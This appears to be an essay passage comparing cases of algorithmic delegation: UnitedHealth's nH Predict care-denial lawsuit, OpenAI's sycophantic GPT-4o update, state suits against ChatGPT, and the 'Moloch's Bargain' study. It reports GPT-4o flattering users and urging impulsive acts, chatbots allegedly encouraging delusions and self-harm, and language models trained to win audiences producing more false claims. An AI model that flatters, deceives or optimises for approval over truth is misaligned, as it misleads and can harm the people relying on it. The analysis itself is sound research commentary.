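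A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end care too early. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, had about 19 days of rehabilitation before the insurer stopped paying. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites internal documents showing that staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Some plaintiffs paid as much as $70,000 themselves, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

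UnitedHealth denies the central claim. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can refuse cover, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, do use the tool to help set the date of each review, when they either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. The prediction could therefore influence when a patient risks losing cover, even if a physician makes every denial.

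The 90% error rate mentioned in many posts about the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

Better data exist on a related decision, whether to admit someone to a nursing facility at all. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that handled their own denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests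 in May 2023, so these figures don't test the tool.

They do show how little a wrong denial can cost an insurer. Across all 19, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so about 83% of denials stood. An insurer that loses an appeal pays for care it should have covered anyway, which is well below what the deterrence condition requires unless someone adds a penalty. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing care, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*.

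In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survive, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, as Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order cited a Senate finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the tool may not explain the rise.

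UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations again in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

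### Chat assistants

When the maker of an AI chat assistant makes a bad decision, the losses can fall on the company or on others. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making the kinds of answer that score well more likely. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

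This was a delegation error in the strict sense, because the model did well on what OpenAI measured. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because users in a small A/B test had liked it.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on a Thursday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users then complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

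OpenAI reversed a change that had done well in its own A/B test, which suggests that thumbs-up ratings were a poor measure of what it wanted. But the reversal was probably easy, since the company could return to an earlier version. Flattery is also easy to spot in a single conversation, whereas someone who slowly comes to depend on an assistant's approval may never complain. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its launch checks.

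State lawsuits filed in 2026 concern graver harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. If the states win, OpenAI will bear some of the losses, but long after the harm occurred.

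El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes language models more deceptive. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions and, in the variant shown here, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on new material, using a separate model to flag false claims.

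| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate against the original | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

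False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise in disinformation cited in the paper's summary is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, misleading sales pitches still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

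The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated buyers could return a product that didn't match its description, so by design the seller bore none of the loss from a lie. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might punish fabrication and reduce the effect.

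### What separates the cases

| Case | Who delegated | What went wrong | Who paid | How fast the delegator changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's trading software | Knight | Millions of unintended orders | Knight and its investors | 45 minutes |
| Zillow's home buying | Zillow | Paid too much for homes | Zillow and its staff | About a month after the quarter ended |
| RealPage's rent software | Landlords | Allegedly helped landlords avoid competing | Allegedly tenants | Several landlords have settled, as did RealPage after about a year in court |
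| nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Allegedly ended care too early | Allegedly patients and their families | Denies the allegations |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts | Users, and OpenAI's reputation | About five days |

Who bears the loss seems to depend mostly on who holds the asset. Knight held the unwanted shares and Zillow held the overpriced homes, so their mistakes reduced the value of their own assets. If Zillow had only sold its forecasts to other home buyers, those buyers would have taken the loss. Landlords own their flats too, but a higher rent makes a flat more valuable to them, and an insurer keeps the money it doesn't spend on care.

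Some losses are also much easier to see than others. Knight's losses appeared within minutes, and Zillow had to value its homes every quarter. But a tenant can't tell whether software or a housing shortage has raised the rent, and a patient's family sees only the denial of its own claim.

Being a customer doesn't always protect people from an algorithm's errors. Tenants are customers of their landlords and patients are customers of their insurers, yet both groups allegedly bore the losses from the errors. Patients may learn how their insurer treats nursing care only when they need it, when it is hard to look for another plan. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, could judge an answer at once and complain in public. People who use feeds can do the same with clickbait, but when every rival's feed is much the same, they, like the tenants, have little chance of finding a better option. A platform also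 owns no asset that loses value when a false post misleads someone.

The comparison is imperfect because the software in the first two cases harmed its owner, while RealPage's and UnitedHealth's tools, if the allegations are true, benefited theirs. A better test would compare companies that buy homes using their own price forecasts with companies that sell such forecasts to others, to see which corrected the same errors sooner.

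### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

The table's cases were chosen to include two in which the company that delegated the decision bore the losses and two in which other people allegedly did, so the even split doesn't show how often each happens. That rate can't be calculated, because nobody keeps a list of all the companies that let software trade, set prices or review claims.

Whether a loss becomes public also depends on who bears it. A listed company has to tell its shareholders about a large loss, but small losses spread over thousands of tenants may stay unknown until somebody sues. Famous cases may therefore understate how often people outside the company using the algorithm bear the losses. The tally of feed decisions may overstate this because it relies heavily on leaks.

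As with feed decisions, a real estimate would need a random sample, in this case of companies that have just started using such software. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one decision. Knight's software made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, which could be counted as one error or as four million.
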